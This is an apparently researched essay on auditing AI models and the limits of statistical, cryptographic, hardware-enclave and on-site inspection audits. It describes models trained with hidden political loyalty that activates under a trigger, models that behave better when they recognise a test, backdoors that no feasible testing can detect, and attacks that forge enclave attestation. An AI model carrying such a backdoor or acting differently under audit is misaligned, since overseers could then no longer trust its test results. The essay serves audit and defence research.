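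A model that fails at rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of answering n independent questions without a failure. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an auditor who sees no failures in n questions can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 1,000 questions, that is 0.3%, so there could still be 3,000 failures if customers made a million such requests.

To show that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million requests, the auditor needs about three million questions without a failure. With only 1,000 questions, the chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million requests would be one in 1,000. With FlashProve, proving three million one-token answers would take about 320 days on one graphics processor, or a little over three days on a hundred. Finding the questions might be harder than finding the processors, because the questions have to be independent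 draws from D, and three million rewordings of 1,000 basic questions would not be independent.

An auditor who knows which topic to test needs far fewer questions. Suppose all the failures concern one topic that makes up one request in 10,000. A failure rate of one in a million overall is then one in 100 within that topic, and about 300 questions on it would be enough.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much such knowledge matters. They trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. The models encouraged such acts in about 70% of conversations where the user held those views, and in at most 2.5% of other conversations.

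Auditors who could only question the models, using five fixed techniques, detected nothing unless they knew which politician the model favoured, even when they knew the condition that triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts. They tried each technique only 30 times per model and level of knowledge, so a single zero is compatible with a detection rate of up to about 10%. But when they didn't know the politician, they detected nothing in any of the 60 combinations of technique, model and level of knowledge for the four main models. An automated auditor that held its own conversations with the models couldn't reliably tell them from ordinary ones either.

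### When a model can recognise the test

A committed model can respond only to its input, so it cannot behave differently because it is being run inside a proof. If the audit questions come from the same distribution as customers' requests, nothing in them marks them as a test. In practice, test questions often look different. They may be tidier, shorter or more openly dangerous, and in the Transluce experiments frontier models changed their behaviour according to who seemed to be asking.

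The commit-sample-prove theorem then holds for the wrong distribution. Let D be the distribution of customers' requests and D′ that of the audit questions. The error rates can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs:

error rate on D ≤ error rate on D′ + TV(D, D′)

Suppose the best possible detector receives either an audit question or a customer's request, with equal chance, and correctly identifies which it is 60% of the time. The distance is then 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so a model that fails on 1% of the audit questions could fail on up to 21% of real requests. Asking more questions from D′ doesn't reduce this gap.

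The auditor could instead sample from the millions of real requests that a popular service receives. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* reviews OATH, which checks fairness on customers' queries in this way, and FairProof, which avoids sampling by giving each customer a certificate of fair treatment for their own case. With such checks, the auditor also doesn't have to keep writing new tests. But the checks come only after customers have started using the model, and the auditor needs either permission to examine private requests or a protocol that hides them.

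### Backdoors that no feasible number of questions can find

Some behaviour stays hidden even when an auditor asks as many questions as is feasible. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave on inputs prepared in a particular way. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from an outside company. With a secret key, the company can get the model to approve any application by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

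The proof uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a possible signature and behaves normally unless the signature is valid. To find an input that sets off the backdoor, a tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature.

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, any training procedure can be altered to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by querying the model. Watching others use the backdoor also does not help anyone use it on new inputs, because seeing valid signatures on some messages does not help anyone sign new ones.

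This does not contradict the commit-sample-prove theorem. Inputs with valid signatures almost never come up by chance, so the model's error rate on D is low, as certified. The danger is that someone can choose such an input on purpose. A less dramatic example is a user who tries many phrasings until a model helps with something it should refuse. A certificate based on random questions shows how often the model fails ordinary users, but it doesn't measure how hard it is for a determined user to make the model fail.

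The signature check is visible to someone who reads the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. But an audit by secure computation keeps the weights secret from the auditor, which also hides anything the lab or one of its employees has put in them.

Reading the weights would not always help either. For some simple networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, even given all the weights and the training data, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to solve. To plant such a backdoor, whoever trains the model tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A proof that the lab followed the agreed training procedure would therefore have to cover those numbers too. The lab and the auditor could choose them together, as the two sides do in the 1987 compiler.

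Researchers have since extended these results to larger networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that backdoored and honest versions of certain deep networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The proof covers only networks with a fixed random first layer and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the backdoor only lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, apply related ideas to modern image networks, but only conjecture that nobody can detect the result. None of this shows that a lab could hide such a backdoor in the weights of a large language model today. The result about questions and answers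 isn't limited to particular kinds of network, and it is the one that matters to an auditor who can't see the weights.

### What defenders can still do

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that data poisoning, a common way of planting a backdoor, can't hide it this well. In data poisoning, the attacker adds training examples that show the model when to misbehave. If training on m labelled examples teaches the model a rule for recognising the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and reconstruct the rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it from such examples either.

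Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theorem. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. This is reassuring for a lab that fears outsiders have tampered with its data, but it helps an auditor much less, because Kaneko assumes that the defender has the weights and a supply of examples that trigger the backdoor. The theorem also does not cover a lab that writes the backdoor directly into the weights or manipulates the random numbers used in training.

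Another approach is to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose a user wants 37 + 25 modulo 100, where counting returns to 0 after 99. The user picks a random number, say 81, and asks the program for 37 + 81, which is 18, and 25 − 81, which is 44. The user then asks for 18 + 44 and gets 62. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so after many repeats with different random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

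Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for models when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a nearly linear relationship. These methods don't need access to the weights or assume the lab is honest. But they need a way to replace one question with several random ones whose answers combine into the answer to the original. Nobody knows how to do that for a request to a chatbot. The paper also describes work by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, who treat the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender and find that defence is possible only in some cases.

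For images and other numerical inputs, a user can add random noise to the input several times and average the answers. The 2022 backdoor paper proves that this blocks triggers much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger, and adding more noise to block it makes the model less accurate.

Tan and colleagues measure the model itself instead of relying on its answers. Their measure, directional sharpness, is how much worse the model does on its training data after a series of small changes to its weights. Models that do well on new data tend to tolerate such changes. In their experiments, the measure flagged overfitted and backdoored models that had good test scores, and a lab could prove the measurement for VGG-11 in 89 minutes without revealing the training data.

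A certificate of the model's sharpness could supplement a test, but the link between sharpness and performance on new data is mainly an observed correlation. The certificate also depends on authenticated training data, so it does not protect against a lab that chooses its data to pass the audit, as the lab did in the experiments with certified accuracy of over 99%. If a backdoor is undetectable even from the weights and training data, no efficient measurement of them can reliably reveal it.

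### Writing "will not help with an attack" as a function

In the cases so far, the auditor has known what counts as a wrong answer. A zero-knowledge proof or secure computation needs a rule that a computer can apply, such as "the answer is C" or "the model approves loans for both groups at rates within two percentage points of each other". *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* allows any such rule as its condition f. Differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what a model reveals about any one person in its training data, has an exact mathematical definition, yet the paper finds no practical rule for testing it.

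"Will not help with an attack" has no exact definition. Whether an answer helps depends on what the person already knows and what they do next. A list of chemicals that people should never store together can prevent an accident or suggest a weapon. Someone can also split a dangerous request into ten questions, each with a harmless answer, and a function that checks one answer at a time would not detect it. "Will not" also covers every possible input, while testing a sample of inputs can only put a bound on how often the model fails.

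An auditor can still specify a narrower property, such as that the model refuses at least 99% of requests drawn from a specified collection. A computer can check for refusals by looking for set phrases, but a model could begin with "I can't help with that" and then help anyway. It could also pass by refusing everything, so the auditor needs to test harmless requests too. The certificate should state the exact rule, because the lab's proof covers only that rule.

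### An automated grader inside the protocol

To judge longer answers, the auditor can use a second model as a grader, G. In the score, zᵢ is then 1 when G(xᵢ, M(w, xᵢ)) = "acceptable", rather than when the answer matches lᵢ. Even if the idea of an acceptable answer is vague, this is a well-defined function, so a protocol can compute it. The proof then establishes that G accepted a certain number of answers, but not that those answers were harmless.

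If the lab agrees to reveal the answers, the auditor can run the grader G on its own computer with little computation. If the lab agrees to reveal only the score, the auditor and the lab have to run G inside the protocol too. This would at least roughly double the computation if G is as large as the tested model, since G has to process both the question and the answer.

A lab that knows the grader G in advance can train its model to score well on G, even with answers that a person would reject. The auditor should therefore keep G secret until the lab has committed to its weights. The auditor should also commit to G beforehand, so that it can't switch to a harsher grader after seeing the answers.

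Graders also make mistakes, and asking more questions doesn't average those mistakes out. In the study of secretly loyal models, Lamerton and Roger compared an automated judge's labels with human labels on 50 conversations. The judge and the humans agreed on 45, and in the other five only the judge flagged disloyal behaviour. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be from about 79% to 96%. The scores from the automated auditor's own judges didn't reliably separate the trained models from ordinary ones, even in some cases where people reading the transcripts could see a difference.

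Suppose 1% of a model's 10,000 answers are harmful. A grader that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag 90 of the 100 harmful answers and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The measured rate would be 5.85%, almost six times the true one. The auditor can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates:

true rate = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

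But if it believes the grader wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers instead of 5%, the same formula gives 2.15%. People would have to check about 1,800 harmless answers to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point.

The no-failure test becomes impractical if the grader wrongly flags about 5% of harmless answers, because three million harmless answers would produce about 150,000 false alarms. People would have to read every flagged answer to check for real failures, and the lab would have to let them see those answers.

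## The case for trusted hardware or direct inspection

If an auditor has to read flagged answers, the lab must already reveal more than a score. Secure computation is also too slow for the largest models. Some researchers would instead run the test inside a sealed processor, at almost normal speed. Others would send auditors into the company to examine its models and records and interview its staff.

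### A chip in place of the trusted person

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area inside a processor. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change what is in it. With attestation, the processor signs a statement of which program it is running there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe an audit that works like this:

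1. The program that controls the enclave is public. The lab and the auditor each build it and compute its fingerprint.
2. The processor loads the program into an empty enclave and takes a fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but decrypting it takes the private key, which never leaves the enclave.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the public key. Nobody should be able to extract the secret key it signs with, and the manufacturer vouches for that key.
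5. The lab and the auditor check the signature and compare the fingerprint with their own. The lab then encrypts its weights for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts its questions and grading program.
6. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and releases a single result.
7. The processor signs a second report, which ties the result to fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the grading program. The enclave publishes this report in a public log.

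The report in step 4 has to include the public key. Otherwise, the lab could pair a genuine report with its own key and decrypt the auditor's questions.

If the hardware works, the chip serves as the trusted party in the ideal world. The lab can't send 21 instead of 16, and the auditor can't switch off a ReLU, because neither takes part in the calculation after uploading its secrets. The enclave can also run the model in its normal decimal arithmetic and then run an automated grader.

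The fingerprint of the weights serves as a commitment. When customers use the model, a second enclave can reject any weights with a different fingerprint and attach a signed report to every answer. This has the same purpose as Sable's zero-knowledge proofs, which take 41 to 50 times as long as the answer.

In return, both sides must trust the same outsiders. The manufacturer must have designed the chip without an exploitable flaw and kept its keys safe, and somebody must keep attackers away from the machine. The encryption must also be secure. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype exchanges keys using an elliptic curve of about 256 bits, the size that came under suspicion in December 2026. Anyone who recorded the upload and could break the curve would get the weights. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that real systems could use post-quantum encryption instead.

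### Almost normal speed

Their own test was slow, because they used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which offered only ordinary processors. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The accuracy below is for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
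|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Eight cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Running the test in the enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as running it on the same four cores without the enclave. Most of the cost came from not using a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues say the total was 21.7 times the cost of running the test on a graphics processor, but that figure matches the four cores without an enclave. The prices in the table put the cost with the enclave at about 48 times as much.

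Generating 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 30 hours and cost about $12. With Sigma, the same answers would take about 28 days at the speed Rajore and colleagues measured on a model of similar size, if each token took as long as the first.

The drop in accuracy came from the compressed model and its shorter context rather than the enclave, since scores were just as low without one. Schnabl and colleagues let the enclave compress the model and sign a report linking the two versions. The report proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that they behave the same way, and the seven-point gap is a reason to test the large one.

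Graphics processors now have their own protected modes. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5% slower on four processors and about 3% slower on eight, similar to the 1% slowdown that Rajore and colleagues found on older hardware.

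The protection adds little computation because the chips encrypt the data that travels between them but do the arithmetic as usual. The main slowdown is a delay of about 12 microseconds whenever the ordinary processor sends the graphics processor an instruction. In a small experiment with 181 instructions per token, this delay made each token take 2.4 times as long. Bundling all the instructions into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. Software that hasn't been tuned in this way can lose 30 to 40% of its speed.

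Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of protection, and they did not test whether the protection works. Still, they tested models with up to 397 billion weights. Das and colleagues projected that Sigma would need six minutes per token for a model of about that size.

Large models need several graphics processors, and another party may control the links between them. On one type of Blackwell machine, the computer's owner still runs the software that manages these links, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). From inside the enclave, the customer can check that the protected mode is on and that the links appear healthy.

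Labs have started to try such tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions a pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The pilot used enclaves on Nvidia's H100 processors, but only for small systems that Anthropic did not sell. Trask and colleagues went further by testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial product.

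### When the lab owns the machine

A lab that won't hand over its weights will probably want to run the test on its own computers. The auditor then relies on a chip to keep secrets from the lab, which owns the chip, controls every other program on the machine and can tamper with the chip undisturbed for months.

Researchers have broken this kind of protection several times since 2025. KU Leuven (2025) announced an attack that anyone with access to a server's main board, such as maintenance staff, can carry out without leaving a trace. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on newer servers using less than $1,000 of equipment, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The researchers extracted keys that Intel's attestation depends on from fully updated machines. They also passed Nvidia's check while running the work itself without protection.

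*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack whose parts cost $159. The attacker needs brief physical access once, to install a device, and can then forge Intel's attestation using software alone. The paper lists insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get that access, but an audited lab would already have it.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. In *Fabricked*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used only software that the computer's operator controls to forge attestation reports and to read and change memory protected by AMD's chips. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack on the same protection, with the same results.

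A lab that can forge a report can defeat the whole audit. It can run any program it likes and show the auditor a forged report with the agreed fingerprint. The auditor then encrypts the questions with a key that the lab controls, so the lab can read them. The lab can return a score of 0.98 with a valid signature, and nothing in the auditor's records would look wrong.

According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to resist attacks that require physical access. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to resist exactly these attacks. Chuang and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that the manufacturers designed these chips for data centres whose operators provide the physical security, while many customers use them to avoid trusting the operator. An auditor who accepts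 an enclave in the lab's own building is relying on a protection that the manufacturers don't claim to offer.

Chuang and colleagues also report that Intel can't repair the memory encryption in its current processors with an update. Some users now send secrets only to particular chips they know are in a secure place. Ordinary attestation identifies the program but not the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker diverts a connection from a genuine machine to a compromised one without the user noticing. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The auditor therefore needs lists of both approved programs and individual chips.

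The lab and the auditor could put the machine in a building that neither controls, such as a government institute, and both could send someone to watch the installation. But the building's operator could attack the chip and copy the weights. The operators of a three-server protocol could also steal the model, but only if two of them worked together.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on chips from different manufacturers. This makes the score more reliable but increases the risk of a leak. Suppose the test is run on three manufacturers' chips, and each chip has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The lab then has a 0.1% chance of being able to falsify all three results, but there is a 27% chance that at least one chip leaks the weights or the questions.

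An enclave still makes cheating harder than a semi-honest software protocol does, because the lab has to break a chip rather than edit a number. It is also the only current method that can hide both the weights and the questions in a reasonable time for a model with hundreds of billions of weights. The best place for it is a guarded site outside the lab.

### A chip that signs messages and keeps no secrets

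Hardware can also support a cryptographic protocol instead of replacing it. *CrypTFlow* (Kumar, Rathee and colleagues, 2019) uses chips to make every party follow a semi-honest protocol. Each party's chip first attests that it is running the agreed protocol. It then rejects any incoming message without a valid signature, draws the random numbers, calculates the next message and signs it.

In the earlier example of multiplying 7 by 5, the lab had to send 63. With trusted hardware, the lab's chip signs 63, and the lab cannot get a signature on 64. The 1987 compiler prevented the same cheating with a zero-knowledge proof for every message, which takes far more work.

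Kumar and colleagues prove that any semi-honest protocol becomes secure against malicious parties in this way, if the chips sign only what the agreed program produces. The protocol tolerates as many corrupt parties as before. The chips don't have to keep the parties' data secret, and the proof holds even if an attacker can read everything in its own chip except the signing key. A lab that reads its chip sees its own weights and random-looking pieces of the questions, both of which it would also see in the semi-honest protocol.

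This protects the questions better than an enclave that holds them in readable form, but it is still vulnerable to the recent attacks. A lab that extracts the attestation key can vouch for its own program, which would sign 64. The protocol would then be only as secure as it was without the chips. The lab would still have to exploit the semi-honest protocol to read the questions, whereas with an ordinary enclave the auditor would send them straight to the lab.

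The experiments used three servers, of which at most one could be corrupt. Classifying an image with the ResNet50 or DenseNet121 network took about 30 seconds with semi-honest security and under two minutes with malicious security. The signed version took 1.25 to 3 times as long as the plain one. At the time, Intel's enclaves had at most 128 MB of fast protected memory, so Kumar and colleagues had to split the calculations into chunks.

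These networks are tiny by today's standards, and the largest one tested had 65 million weights. Newer protocols have also reduced the need for such chips. Mosformer's purely cryptographic checks make its runs three to four times as long, which is not much worse than the slowdown with the chips. Neither system prevents input substitution, because each party still chooses what it enters at the start.

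### Letting auditors into the company

Brundage and colleagues think an audit should cover the whole company, because an audit of one model can be right about that model and still give the wrong impression of the company's risks. They want auditors to get "deep, secure access" to information the company doesn't publish.

Direct inspection of a model can include access to its weights, its internal values during a calculation, and versions without safeguards, as well as permission to retrain it. Retraining can bring out abilities that a model doesn't show in an ordinary test. An auditor who can read the weights also has a chance of finding the signature check in the first backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described, which no feasible number of questions would reveal. Inspection of the company can include incident reports, minutes of meetings, records of how it used its computing power,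 and interviews with staff.

To protect these secrets, auditors can work at the lab's offices or on monitored laptops, and the lab can divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Companies considering a merger already protect confidential documents in a similar way, by giving them to a "clean team" whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Auditors would sign confidentiality agreements and be liable for breaches. Brundage and colleagues also want to prevent the lab from watching the tests, so the auditor's questions need protection even with direct inspection.

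They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are from January 2026:

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor assumes | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface, some internal documents | The lab's statements are largely true | Now |
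| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals of key systems, logs, safety documents, staff interviews | The lab isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything about all models, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
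| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | The lab may use every opportunity to cheat | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

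### How the levels compare with the cryptographic definitions

AAL-2 is close to the semi-honest model. The auditor reproduces some of the lab's tests and compares the lab's written rules with what its staff do. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but Brundage and colleagues say it can't detect sophisticated fraud. AAL-1 requires more trust, because the auditor mostly has to believe what the lab says about its systems.

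At AAL-4, the auditor expects deception, as in the malicious model. The malicious definition covers even tricks that nobody has thought of, but AAL-4 is meant to detect violations before they do significant harm, and Brundage and colleagues accept that a completely new trick might succeed.

AAL-3 falls between the two. It should detect most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expects the lab to exploit every gap shouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high.

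A maliciously secure protocol doesn't stop a lab from testing its cautious model and selling another. An auditor at AAL-1 who uses such a protocol can be sure the arithmetic is correct, but may have only the lab's word that it tested the right model. An auditor at AAL-2 compares the tested model with the deployed one, using statistical signatures in their answers, and an auditor at AAL-3 can also see which models the lab's computers are running.

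### What an auditor sees inside that a score leaves out

Frontier companies run many models at once, including research versions, special versions for large customers and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. Auditors learn little about the rest by examining only the best-known one. Records of computing power can reveal a large training run or an internal system that the company never mentioned, whereas questioning the public model would not.

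The same weights can also behave differently if a lab relaxes a filter, changes the hidden instructions or lets the model use a new tool. A commitment to the weights alone would stay the same, so the customer's check would still pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automatic monitoring of such changes and certificates that expire when an important assumption no longer holds.

A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still help when a larger program breaks the task into steps and runs it for hours. But a model with worrying abilities can be safe behind good controls. An auditor has to examine the model together with the software and controls around it to know whether it is safe in use.

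The audit also doesn't show whether the company stores its model's weights securely. Even if the company guards its public interface well, a thief who stole the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards that the audit measured. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already lost AI research secrets to theft.

An auditor can also use interviews and internal records to learn how a company makes decisions, including who may approve a release, whether staff followed the procedure last time and whether they tend to cut corners. Cryptographers could extend a commitment to cover filters and hidden instructions, but no protocol can determine whether employees feel free to report a problem.

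### What cryptographers can reply

Inspection depends on what the lab agrees to show. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments use only public information and products. When developers share more, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of those assessments. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw negative conclusions when a lab refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

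A lab also has to consent to a cryptographic test, but only once. After it has committed to its weights and agreed on the function, it can stop the run but can't influence the result. During an inspection lasting months, it can influence the result every time it chooses a document to share or prepares an employee for an interview.

The law doesn't yet fill this gap for customers. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations with the goals of service security. None of the seven covered, from the customer's side, whether a provider serves the model it promised.

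Inspectors can also make mistakes, take bribes or go easy on a company they hope to work for. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period before inspectors can take such jobs and, from AAL-3, that someone other than the audited company pay them. But these rules don't change how much an inspector could leak. An inspector with full access could help someone steal all the weights, while a score reveals at most a few bits about them.

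At the highest level, AAL-4, inspectors still rely on attestation from trusted chips to show what the lab's hardware is doing and on cryptographic records to show that nobody has altered the logs. AAL-4's designers plan to dismantle samples of the hardware to look for tampering, which addresses some of the attacks of 2025 and 2026. They concede that even AAL-4 couldn't detect someone exploiting an unknown weakness in a long-trusted algorithm. Until outsiders know which algorithms Anthropic and OpenAI have found to be weak, an inspector at either company can't be sure that nobody has rewritten a log just because its signature is intact.

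## Whether a lab would cheat and whether the risk of being caught deters it

An auditor could use a semi-honest protocol if the lab would never falsify a test. If the lab would cheat whenever it could, the auditor would need malicious security, which today works only for small models. The choice of protocol therefore depends partly on how labs behave and what they stand to lose if caught.

### What a lab gains and risks

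A false pass can be worth a lot of money, because a failed test may delay a release or lose the lab a contract. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that the companies now under scrutiny are seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings. A lab can also profit by cheating after the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that large models are expensive to run, so a provider can raise its profits by quietly serving a smaller or compressed one.

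However, a lab that cheats risks its reputation, legal liability and exposure by an employee. Labs also have a political reason to keep audits credible. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Ough (2026) suggests in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that such arrangements might reduce pressure from legislators, a benefit that a proven fraud would undo. Days before Amodei's promise, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. His warning shows that lab employees sometimes speak out, although it wasn't about false test results.

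Volkswagen cheated despite having all these reasons to be honest. From 2009 to 2015, it sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Although the cheating required engineers to write this software, about 11 million cars had it by the time the company confessed. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, and Volkswagen misled regulators for more than a year afterwards. The affair has cost the company over €30 billion.

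The penalty was enormous but didn't deter the people responsible, presumably because they didn't expect anyone to test the cars on the road. Volkswagen also didn't need to falsify a measurement. The test equipment correctly measured a car that was emitting less than usual, so a maliciously secure protocol would have certified the result. An AI lab could do the same by submitting its cautious version or a model that behaves better when it detects the audit. Someone would have to compare the test with ordinary use to catch the lab, as the researchers did with Volkswagen.

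### Do AI services deliver the model they advertise?

Several teams have made this comparison for companies that host models with public weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each question from a service and from a reference copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets came from the same distribution. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models failed this test. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering the same model, gpt-oss-120B, and found their scores on a mathematics competition differed by up to 9.5 percentage points.

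These differences do not prove fraud. *DiFR* (2025) checked several services offering Llama 3.1 8B. One was close to the lower-precision version it advertised, but others differed more from the reference. The larger differences could come from heavy compression or from something harmless, such as a different way of splitting text into tokens. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) likewise concludes that the answers alone can't show whether a provider made an ordinary engineering choice or broke its promise.

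The evidence against unofficial resellers is stronger. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 offerings from three services that claimed to pass customers' requests on to well-known models. Eleven failed a test that identifies models by their answers, and three more deviated substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% on a medical test through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The tests can't establish intent, though, and most such resellers are individuals who hide their identity, so they have far less to lose than a company that signs an audit contract.

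None of these studies shows whether a frontier lab serves the model it claims to, because outsiders have no reference copy of a secret model. Subtle substitutions are hard to detect even with a reference copy. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of its compressed version, and the classifiers did no better than chance. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Few researchers look for such substitutions. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of AI services and found that only 13.3% were about service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. The lack of a proven case against a frontier lab is therefore only weak evidence that labs are honest.

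### Choosing which results to publish

There is better evidence that labs select favourable results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and that providers could test many variants and publish only the best score. To see how much luck alone could contribute, Singh, Nan and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

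LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that this difference is within the margin of error. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, also says that its rules on private testing have been public since March 2024 and apply to everyone. It estimates that picking the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points, a gain that disappears as new votes come in. Neither side is neutral, since several of the critics work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena is probably right that the effect is smaller than the critics' simulations suggest, because those simulations depend on an assumed spread of scores. But a provider can still exploit differences within the margin of error by publishing its luckiest result.

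The same trick would work in an audit. If a model's true success rate is 87%, its score on 1,000 questions has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. A lab that tests 27 equally good versions on fresh questions and publishes the best result can expect to report about 89%. No protocol forbids this, because every score is correct. To prevent it, the auditor needs a contract under which it registers every test in advance and publishes every result. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to adopt a similar rule.

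Meta also came close to input substitution. Its published score came from an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta had labelled the tested version experimental, so it did not completely hide the substitution, but a reader who saw only the ranking could easily have missed it.

Labs can also influence what auditors publish. On 13 October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over outside evaluators' findings, according to two people familiar with the talks. A month earlier, Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had made a similar promise. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Another person told Reuters that such secrets can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk,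 which leads to arguments about what to remove.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports the companies' answers. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes secret details and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. The sources said both labs had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

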